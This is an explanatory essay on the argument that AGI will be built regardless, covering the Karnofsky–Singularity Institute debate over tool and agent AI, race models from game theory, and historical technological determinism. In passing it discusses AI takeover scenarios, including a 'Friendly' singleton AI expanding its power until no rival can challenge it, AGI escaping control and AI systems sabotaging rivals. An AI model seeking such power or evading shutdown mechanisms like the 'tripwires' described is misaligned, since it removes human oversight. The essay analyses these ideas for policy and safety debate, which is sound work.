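# The argument that AGI will be built regardless, and what it justifies building

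## The argument and where it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all intellectual work. Some people who think AGI could be dangerous also believe that humans will eventually build it, that it will act on its own, and that no single developer or country can prevent this by abstaining. They see this as a reason to build a safe one first. People have used the argument to defend donating to the Singularity Institute, a small research charity, and, more recently, working at companies that compete to build AGI. Much of the argument's vocabulary comes from a 2012 dispute between the institute and Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

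### The Singularity Institute and its critic

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, according to the history *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its central worry dates to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good proposed that machines clever enough to improve themselves would keep finding improvements and leave human abilities far behind. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the Institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from such an "intelligence explosion".

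The Institute's remedy was Friendly AI, its term for an AGI whose goals are in harmony with what humans want. To create one, it sought to develop safety theory, or research on how to make an AGI's goals and behaviour safe, which both sides in 2012 called "Friendliness theory". The Institute could give the theory to other developers or use it to build an AGI of its own. Karnofsky had the impression that the staff took the second option quite seriously. He recalled in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that they considered it a real possibility that they would build AGI themselves, well ahead of any other group.

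Donors kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on the discussion site Less Wrong in May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) explained why he would not recommend it. He objected partly to the organisation, which had few achievements and few impressive endorsements, and had lost $118,803 to theft in a year when its budget was $541,080. He also objected to its argument, because he thought that even a carefully designed Friendly agent would probably turn out badly, that the Institute had ignored a safer kind of AI, and that its picture of the future required many separate assumptions to hold at once. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, read a draft and conceded that the complaints were either correct, or incorrect but not yet clearly answered by the Institute in writing.

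Karnofsky told the Institute in an earlier interview that a Friendly AI would do astronomical good if it came before an unfriendly one. He doubted that the Institute's work made a Friendly AI any more likely to come first. The text of the interview is available from Open Philanthropy (2011), the funder he went on to lead.

### Tool AI and agent AI

The safer kind of AI Karnofsky had in mind was a "tool", which he contrasted with an "agent". Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity P, given a body of data D. An agent then carries out that action. A tool instead gives its user a readable summary of the calculation, including the best action, its likely intermediate effects and other actions that score well, and leaves any action to people.

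Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The software scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Nothing in the program rewards it for getting the driver to follow its advice, so he saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone.

He had worked out the idea a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Institute. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) includes notes of their call and their emails, in which Karnofsky sketched a "Google Maps AGI" in a few lines of code. The program turns the user's request into a scoring function U. For every action a on a fixed list, it predicts the outcome f(a, D) from the data D and computes the score U(f(a, D)). The last line reports the action with the highest score to the user. If that line executed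 the action instead, the program would be an agent.

Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function f had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. Tallinn replied that f was the part that worried him, because a predictor good enough for an AGI might have to do a great deal to make its predictions. He also asked whether it would be trivial to turn the tool into an agent by adding a loop that consults the predictor and pursues a goal. Karnofsky answered "probably though not definitely". A developer who has a tool AGI may therefore be a short step from having an agent, whatever the first builder intended.

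Karnofsky's tool has no goals, unlike the "Oracle AI" that the Institute had sometimes discussed. He understood an Oracle as a system with its own goals that people either confine and question, or design to have the goal of answering helpfully. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) saw less difference between the two and classed Karnofsky's tools as planning Oracles that do not modify themselves.

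Karnofsky thought it natural to expect that AGI could run as a tool, since nearly all existing software could, and he asked why the Institute was preparing for agents. He had heard three answers. Some people said that an AGI would arise by rewriting its own code and become an agent in the process. Others pointed out that a tool would need to gather data, which is already a way of acting in the world. Others argued that people would choose to build agents to gain power quickly and outrun rival teams. The inevitability argument comes from this third answer, which is about how people behave and would hold even if tool AGI were feasible.

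### The argument step by step

Readers of Less Wrong soon took the point further. In the discussion thread *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, one commenter called the distinction between tools and agents a distraction. However many companies decided to build only tools, the commenter wrote, someone would make an agent once humans were able to, so it was imperative that somebody at least try to make a friendly one first. The commenter presented this as the Institute's position without quite endorsing it, and compared Karnofsky to a person who, before 1945, proposed that physicists all agree to work on something less destructive than the atomic bomb. Another defender of the Institute argued that its preferences about AI design made no practical difference, because somebody would eventually use the worst possible design, and humanity would have no defence without a Friendly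 AI already in place.

Put in order, the argument is this:

1. Someone will build AGI, whatever any one developer or country decides.
2. That AGI, or at least one of the AGIs that people build, will be an agent.
3. An agent with the wrong goals would be catastrophic, and an agent will have the wrong goals unless its makers take great care.
4. Therefore a careful group should act before a careless one does.

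Steps 1 and 2 make up the inevitability premise. Step 3 is the Institute's older claim about the danger of AGI. In Karnofsky's summary, an AGI would try to maximise a utility function (a rule that scores every possible outcome), humans would be too weak to stop it, and what humans value is a tiny part of what such a function could reward. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) say more simply in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that the machines that take control of the future may not share our values, and that the change could be sudden.

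There is a gap between steps 3 and 4. If careless developers will build dangerous agents anyway, it is not obvious how building one safe agent first helps. Another commenter in the thread, giving a layman's account of the Institute's view, filled the gap with a "singleton": the Friendly AI would expand its power until no other AI could challenge it. The commenter allowed that the plan could fail but said it would be worth trying if success were likely enough, and people in the discussion had suggested that a 10% chance would do. So the argument as its defenders understood it requires the first safe agent to stop all later unsafe ones, which is more than setting a good example or winning a market.

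The Institute itself was more cautious about step 1. Karnofsky summarised its view as "some chance" of AGI within 20 to 100 years, and Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote only that humans may create human-level AI this century. A chance of AGI is enough to justify some safety research, but it is a weaker reply to someone who proposes building tools instead, because that person can advise everyone not to build agents. The claim that agents will be built regardless counters that advice, which is presumably why it appeared so quickly after Karnofsky raised his objection.

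### Three meanings of "inevitable"

People who call agent AGI inevitable may mean any of three things, and they do not justify the same conduct.

In its weakest sense, the claim means that AGI is possible and attractive, and so will come eventually. The commenter who had brought up the atomic bomb retreated to this version. When another participant replied that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has built cobalt bombs (nuclear weapons designed to spread lasting radioactive fallout), the commenter admitted to overgeneralising. The commenter now argued that AI, unlike a doomsday weapon, holds out the promise of something priceless, which makes its creation "a certainty along a long enough timeline". That may well be true, but it would be true whether AGI came in ten years or in five hundred, and if it is five hundred, almost anything a group did today would be premature. Karnofsky had told Tallinn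 that the Institute's work seemed a bit like designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. Tallinn answered that he thought of AGI as a terminal disease, for which nobody waits until the ideal moment to look for a cure, and he put the probability of AGI within two decades at 10% or more. Karnofsky found the estimate reasonable. Tallinn's case for urgency rested on this forecast and the size of the stakes, and did not require AGI to be inevitable.

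A second meaning is that AGI will come soon unless many actors coordinate. Tallinn wrote in one of his emails that when several groups run competing systems, each is under enormous pressure to make its own the most powerful, to cut the time the system spends waiting for a human, and to sabotage the others. A developer who slows down alone therefore loses ground and changes little. AGI is then inevitable from each developer's standpoint, but a binding agreement among them could still change the result.

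The strongest version of the argument is that AGI will come soon whatever anyone does. Few people defend this in full. Karnofsky came fairly close in July 2025, after joining the AI company Anthropic, in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He expected that if everyone who shares his fears about AI stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining developers want to win and would take up the investment and much of the talent. He therefore rejected the common picture of the race as a coordination problem, in which everybody would like to go slower and nobody dares to. Yet he also said that he saw no way to a low level of risk without government policy, and that high assurance would require ending the race and holding everyone to the same rules. His claim is that the withdrawal of worried people would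 not stop AGI, which leaves open whether governments could.

It is also a judgement rather than a measurement, and Karnofsky has a personal interest in it. He works at Anthropic, his wife is its president and a co-founder, and the couple have a large financial stake in the company. He is well placed to know the other developers, and his view of them may be right, but he has an obvious reason to believe that the race would go on without Anthropic.

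The inevitability premise, in the form "whatever any one developer or country decides", is true under both the second and third meanings, but the two support different conclusions. If broad coordination could keep unsafe agents from being launched, the premise is no reason to dismiss coordination. If nothing could stop them, all efforts at prevention would be wasted, including building the singleton, whose purpose is to prevent other agents. A defender of the Institute's plan therefore needs to hold both that human institutions cannot stop unsafe agents and that a Friendly AI could.

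### What people conclude from it

The claim that a careful group should act first does not specify what the group should do. Participants in the debate have made at least five recommendations, and each depends on an assumption beyond the premise that AGI will be built regardless.

- Build a safe agent. The group must be able to finish ahead of everyone else and to get the agent's goals right.
- Supply safety theory to other builders. The builders who matter must be willing to use it, even at some cost in speed.
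- Raise awareness of the danger. Developers or officials must be ignorant of it now and must act differently once they know.
- Build a non-agent AI, such as Karnofsky's tool. It must protect people against the agents that others build, or take away the reason to build them.
- Prevent the launch of unsafe agents. Somebody must have the means to detect and stop them.

Supporters of the Institute did not always distinguish between these. Tallinn thought its greatest contribution so far was pointing out the problem, since many AI developers he talked to were unaware of it. But when asked to choose, he said tools for making AGI safer were clearly more valuable than awareness. His example was "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AGI if it behaved unexpectedly.

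Karnofsky ran into the same ambiguity when the Institute's leaders answered his post, and he distinguished three missions it might have. The Institute might be assembling a team to build a Friendly AGI, developing a theory of safe goals that works without trial and error for another team to build into its own AGI, or trying to reduce the risks of AGI by whatever means prove effective, including the other two. He granted that several of his criticisms lose force against the broad mission. But he thought a donor should then demand more of the organisation, because a group that might do anything useful is harder to hold to account than one with a narrow task, clear competitors and clear results to show. The Institute's leaders replied that a self-improving agent was only one approach under consideration, and that deciding among approaches was part of the work.

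The inevitability premise fits the broad mission best. If agents will be built regardless, that is a reason to look for whatever reduces the harm they do, but not yet to prefer a Friendly agent, or a theory of one, to the alternatives.

Karnofsky has since withdrawn much of his 2012 position. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) described going from a sceptic to an advocate of funding work on AI risk. He had once thought that the difference between tools and agents explained why experts ignored the Institute, but he came to think that the experts had mostly not considered the matter. He also saw a greater risk than before that tool AI would prove infeasible. His answer to the argument from a race does not depend on tools, though, because it assumes that people will choose agents. He had made a similar point to Tallinn in 2011, arguing that greedy or malicious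 owners of a tool AGI would have no use for research on Friendliness.

The 2012 answer is that a programmer who launches an agent to gain power before others do is already ignoring ordinary caution. Such a programmer is unlikely to stop and apply safety theory, which would slow the project. The right response is therefore security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents, rather than more theory or more awareness of Friendliness.

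## Why someone might build AGI whatever others decide

The inevitability premise is true if even one group builds AGI, though most of the groups able to build it may decide against it. The likelihood of the premise therefore depends partly on how many groups are able to build AGI.

### Counting groups and years

Suppose n groups can build AGI and each independently does so with probability p. The probability that all of them refrain is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one builds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For ten groups with a 10% chance each, this is 65%. For thirty groups it is 96%, even though each group is 90% likely to hold back.

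The result depends heavily on p. If each of the thirty groups has a 1% chance of building, the chance that somebody does is only 26%. Making every group more reluctant can therefore make it much less likely that anyone builds AGI, even if no group's chance falls to zero.

The result depends even more on the assumption that the groups decide independently, which a shared rule would undermine. Suppose all thirty groups are subject to one international ban with a 10% chance of collapsing, and that they all build if it collapses and none build if it holds. Each group still has a 10% chance of building, but the chance that anybody builds is now 10% instead of 96%. A real ban would not work this neatly, because some groups would cheat while it held. Still, anyone who counts groups and concludes that AGI is nearly certain to be built has already assumed that no shared rule will work.

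People disagree about that assumption. In *Why is AGI/ASI Inevitable?*, Amy asked Less Wrong readers whether people could simply decide not to build AGI. One reader replied that everyone who could and otherwise would build it must either choose not to or be stopped, and that stopping them takes rules backed by monitoring and force. That reader did not expect such rules in time. Another was confident that governments could coordinate well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

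The same calculation applies to years as to groups. If there is a 2% chance each year that somebody builds AGI, the chance that it happens within a century is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The chance that it happens within 20 years is only 33%, and the yearly chance would have to be nearly 10% to raise that to 87%. So a person can be right that AGI is very likely in the long run and still have little reason to expect it soon.

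Even the long-run claim holds only if the yearly chance doesn't fall too quickly. The commenter who called AGI "a certainty along a long enough timeline" was right if the chance stays at 2%, or at any fixed level above zero. But if it began at 2% and halved every ten years, perhaps because governments got better at enforcing a ban, the total chance of AGI ever being built would never exceed about 26%. The yearly chance could also rise as computers become cheaper and more groups become able to build AGI.

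### The unilateralist's curse

The people who build AGI need not be greedy or reckless. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagined several agents who want only the common good, each able to carry out an initiative alone. Each agent estimates the initiative's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Some will estimate too high and others too low, so whoever has the highest estimate in effect decides for everybody. Harmful initiatives therefore happen too often, and more often as the number of agents grows.

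The formula is the same as before, except that p is now the probability that one agent mistakes a harmful initiative for a good one. If the initiative's true value is −1 and the agents' errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent makes the mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of four agents makes it is about 50%.

AGI fits this description fairly well, because the people who might build it disagree about how dangerous it is. One of the replies to Amy pointed out that developers who do not expect a badly designed AGI to cause extinction may believe they are racing towards a utopia. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that the least cautious actor could determine the outcome. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but AI developers read much of the same research, so thirty developers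 may make far fewer than thirty independent judgements. That does little to reduce the danger if they are all too optimistic.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" as a remedy, under which agents become less willing to act alone. One way to follow it is to assume that your own estimate is the highest in the group, and to act only if the initiative still looks good. In their example, the true value is as likely to be positive as negative, and errors in the agents' estimates are as widely spread as the true values. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two agents and to 1 for each of four. The advice also applies to a careful group that wants to build a safe AGI first, since its confidence in its own design may be the highest estimate in the field.

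*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the lesson and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support it. The concession matters, but less for AGI than for most initiatives, because a long record of bold acts that turned out well is weak evidence about an act that nobody could undo.

The curse also hinders agreements that need everyone to take part, because any one agent can spoil them. Bostrom and colleagues give treaties and the veto in the United Nations Security Council as examples. If a ban on AGI required thirty governments to ratify it, and each independently refused with probability 0.1, there would be a 96% chance of at least one refusal. A ban that most governments could enforce on the rest would avoid this problem.

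### Two kinds of race

So far p has been a fixed number, but in a race each developer's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. The incentives to go ahead are strong. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, the blogger natezsharpe lists commercial competition, money, military supremacy and the belief that technological progress is both good and inevitable. natezsharpe adds that people may privately agree the race is madness and still not want to be the ones urging caution while others surge ahead. Whether developers are really trapped in the race depends on how they rank the possible outcomes. Two games from game theory describe the main possible rankings. In the table, each number is what one of two developers gets.

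| Outcome for the developer | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It builds alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both build | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

The numbers for the prisoner's dilemma come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which uses them to set out a view it rejects. If the rival holds back with probability q, the expected payoff is 4q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 2q, for building and 3q for holding back. Building has the higher expected payoff for every q from 0 to 1, so the developer builds whatever it thinks the rival will do. The rival reasons the same way, so both build and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

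The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each could leave to catch a hare alone. Here building alone is worth less than joint restraint, because an AGI that escapes control harms its builder too. If the other side holds back with probability q, holding back is worth 3q and building is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so holding back is better when q is above one half. Both sides holding back and both sides building are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

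In a stag hunt, the belief that AGI is inevitable can be self-fulfilling. If each developer thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will hold back, the expected payoff is 1.8 for holding back and 1.6 for building, so both hold back. Suppose someone then persuades them that AGI is coming regardless, and each lowers the chance to 40%. The expected payoff is now 1.2 for holding back and 1.4 for building, so both build. Although the technology and the payoffs for each outcome haven't changed, each developer will see the other building and conclude that the prediction was right.

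A country that races may convince its opponent that it must race too, and so cause the race it feared. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could happen between the United States and China. In 2025 they did not believe that a race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, talent still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers let anyone download many of the leading models.

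Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to rivals this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round, a player could choose safe development and move one step, or choose unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more money but carried a growing risk of a setback. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and when they were falling behind. However, the researchers found these patterns only after their planned tests showed no significant effect from raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% or from players' general attitudes to risk. The setback also affected only the player who suffered it, whereas everyone shares the danger that makes AGI a possible stag hunt.

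### How much winning is worth

The threshold of one half depends on the numbers in the table. If building alone were worth 2.9 instead of 2, a developer would need to be about 91% sure that its rival would hold back before doing the same. If it were worth 3, the developer would need to be certain. So a small increase in the value of winning can mean that preventing a race takes near-perfect trust, when moderate trust would have been enough before.

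Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first reduce the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race, to reflect the risk of catastrophe, which leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place. They then reduce the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3. They argue that the first country to build AGI might not be able to dominate the others, because rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres, and because a small lead might not be enough. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on those numbers racing is never worse than holding back, and is better if there is any chance that the rival races. Their case for restraint therefore needs more support, and they argue that cooperation, and perhaps deterrence, can make the rival less likely to race. They also acknowledge that human extinction may be much worse than domination by an adversary, which would make racing less attractive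 than their tables suggest.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats a race to superintelligence, an AI far beyond human abilities, as a stag hunt, which it calls a "trust dilemma". In its example, the United States thinks there is a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence if the United States does not. A person who believes the inevitability premise would put that chance near 100%, and in a stag hunt that person should build. The example shows that restraint can be sensible for a country that does not expect its rival to build, but it gives that person no reason to lower their estimate.

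*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on Less Wrong, criticizes most public discussion for taking the prisoner's dilemma for granted. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, instead compares the race to rival cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates. Each horse may contain treasure or enemy soldiers, so the fact that other cities are pulling theirs in doesn't obviously give a city reason to want the biggest one. An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, also disputes the value of winning, arguing that competition in AI has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy what the leader learns, so racing ahead often speeds them up.

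These arguments make the stag hunt plausible but do not settle the question, because developers act on the payoffs they believe in. A company that thinks its own AGI will probably be safe may value building alone at 4, while its critics value it at 2. The unilateralist's curse then applies again, since the most optimistic company is the most likely to believe it is in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Racing to the Precipice

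*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how carefully teams build, which neither game covers. In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

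A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success no better than a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping safety precautions. When µ is small, the teams are close in ability and skipping a few precautions can decide who wins.

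When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. If the winner's AI works with probability s, beating a rival is worth se to the team, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the team would have won one time in n anyway, and its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, they take every precaution.

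With µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses one fifth, and the chance rises to 80%. If enmity were only 0.5, the two teams would choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between groups and encouraging them to merge.

More surprisingly, knowledge adds to the danger. A team that knows its own capability will cut safety if it knows that it is weak. If everyone's capabilities are public, the leader has to worry about the runner-up. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability. To win, the runner-up must go at least Δ below the leader's safety level s, which would make its victory worth s − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader can deter it only by keeping s no higher than Δ/e. Close races are therefore the most dangerous. These are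 the chances of disaster when e = 1 and µ = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Both patterns have exceptions. When enmity and µ are low, the race can be safer if capabilities are public than if each team knows only its own. When teams know only their own capability and µ is high, adding teams can make disaster less likely, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, for instance, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

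The model assumes that AGI will be built, so it can't support the inevitability premise. No team in it can decline to race, and one of them always finishes. The model does give a reason to expect that competing developers would build AGI carelessly.

### Race models from 2026

More recent models let developers slow down. Their findings about the number of competitors mostly match those of Armstrong and colleagues. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and disaster becomes more likely. They also find that, once the market is large enough, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A forecast that companies will stop racing when they see the danger may therefore be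 wrong even if the companies calculate correctly.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the effect of a shared rule. In its scenario, three laboratories take AI from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. When they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all limited the share of computing power used to improve capabilities, at a level set to serve their joint interest, it would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. If only one laboratory keeps to the limit, the others only partly slow down, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

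In this result, laboratories race largely because they are competing for first place. A laboratory might also hurry because it is impatient for its rewards or bears only part of the danger it creates. But those two motives could justify giving up only about one-eleventh of the reduction in danger that one more month of delay would bring at racing speed. The desire to win has to explain the rest. Gan's figures are illustrative, however. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the competition so that the laboratories choose the racing speed already assumed. The calculation shows how strong competition must be to produce such a race, but gives no independent evidence that one will occur.

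Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find something like the stag hunt at intermediate levels of risk, but not at every level. They model two firms that can change speed at any time, or stop. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research or in institutions, moves forward at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is beyond the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The outcome depends on how great the risk is:

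- If it is low, racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown. Unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, they would not want one, because each earns more when both race than when both keep pace with safety.
- If it is intermediate, racing and keeping pace with safety are both equilibria, as in the stag hunt.
- If it is high, unrestrained racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm in the lead does better to slow down for a while even if its rival never does.

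In one of the model's intermediate cases, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up and then resumes racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The leader therefore races if it expects the rival to race throughout, although both firms would earn more if both kept pace with safety. In the high-risk case, by contrast, the desire for profit alone can lead both firms to restrain themselves, without a law or any concern for others. This is an objection to the idea that competition makes a dangerous AGI inevitable, but it assumes that both firms know the risk. Real developers disagree about the risk, and one that underestimates it might race where a better-informed firm would stop.

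Fudenberg and Koh also differ on information, finding that a joint slowdown is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems for a time, because a cheat can build a longer lead before the other notices. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their safety level once and cannot react to one another, so they can use what they know only to decide how much safety to sacrifice, whereas firms that can watch and respond can also use it to catch a cheat. Gan finds that if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. The effect would be weaker in practice, since laboratories publish late and leave things out. The result in *Racing to the Precipice* is therefore a poor argument for secrecy between developers who are trying to keep an agreement.

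Competition can also cause delay. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that firms may release AI too early to gain the advantage of being first, but may also wait in order to learn from a rival's experiments for free. These models also make simplifications that could skew their results in either direction. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which treats the race as a contest between two identical players, makes a similar assumption. If racing takes people and computers away from safety research, such models understate its danger. If safety researchers need advanced systems to study, slowing down may improve safety less than the models suggest.

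### Which game the players describe

American officials have mostly talked as though they were in a prisoner's dilemma. The government's AI Action Plan, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. In 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries reaching AGI before authoritarian ones. These statements suggest that the officials and executives place a high value on building alone. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, an analysis for the research organisation RAND, starts from the same game. The United States and China would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating,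 but their incentives lead each to sabotage the other.

It is less clear that China sees itself as being in a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment supported the view that China was racing to AGI.

The companies' language changed in September 2026, when Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. As Fudenberg and Koh report, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to back international work on the tools needed for pacing.

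Public support for pacing does not show that the companies are in a stag hunt. In both tables, a company prefers joint restraint to a race, so a chief executive in either game could sincerely call for everyone to slow down. The games differ in what the company would do if it were sure that its rivals had stopped. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed later that month, does not reveal what they would do in that case either. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but it sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

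An agreement would have to do different things depending on whether developers are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, developers would hold back if they had good evidence that the others were doing the same, so inspections might be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma they would cheat even with that evidence, so an agreement would also need penalties large enough to make cheating worse for them than holding back. Karnofsky's view in 2025 was bleaker than either game implies, because he thought many developers did not want to slow down. Developers who prefer a race to joint restraint have no reason to negotiate, so only someone with power over them, such as a government, could hold them back.

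## Whether technologies have been held back before

Models of a race show why developers might build AGI despite the danger, but not how often people with such incentives go ahead. The best evidence about that comes from the history of other technologies. Believers in restraint face a hard test, because a single builder is enough to make the inevitability premise true.

### The determinist case

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. A technology that nobody prioritizes may still arrive, because general progress in instruments and understanding can make it so easy to develop that a tiny effort succeeds, or can open another route to the same capability.

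Bostrom did not claim that the conjecture must be true. Some possible technologies might be too difficult ever to develop, and people might never develop others that they could. A ban on AGI that held forever would make AGI an exception of the second kind. He also noted that people who have a capability need not use it, and that the order in which technologies arrive may change their effects. The conjecture contains no dates, so it supports only the weakest meaning of "inevitable", that AGI will come eventually if research continues.

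In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the much stronger claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anybody chooses. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which reaches the bottom even if people put barriers in its way. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

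Barnett and colleagues cite simultaneous inventions as part of their evidence. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues think AI follows the same pattern. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power needed to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022. They also point to civilisations that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, Spanish and Aztec societies had been apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farms, currency, the concept of zero and professional armies.

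They also cite failed attempts to suppress technologies. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but could not stop the spread of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The American government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years.

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge apparent exceptions. Governments were able to restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, but cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation. They conclude that people cannot forgo a technology that promises quick and overwhelming economic or military gains. Since a machine could in principle perform any task, they expect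 AI to be the clearest example yet.

This rule is easier to defend than the comparison with a stream, but in proposing it Barnett and colleagues concede that governments may be able to delay such a technology. A delay of several decades would matter a great deal to someone who fears that nobody yet knows how to make AGI safe. Barnett and colleagues oppose delay because automation would bring medical cures and abundance. That may be a good reason to want AGI soon, but it has no bearing on whether anyone could hold it back.

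### What simultaneous invention proves

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any single inventor. The idea was already old. Merton (1963) observed that scientists, historians, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all repeatedly pointed out multiple discoveries over the previous century and a half.

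A list of coincidences shows that simultaneous discovery happens, but not how often. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that also counted discoveries made by only one person or team. Structural biologists deposit their models of proteins in a shared database before publication, which lets researchers see when two teams were working on the same protein. This happened for 2.9% of proteins. A 1966 survey of American academics implies that a rival beat them to about 2.5% of their projects. The rate for patents is far lower, at roughly 0.02%. Between 1998 and 2014 the American patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, compared with about 6.3 million successful applications over a similar period.

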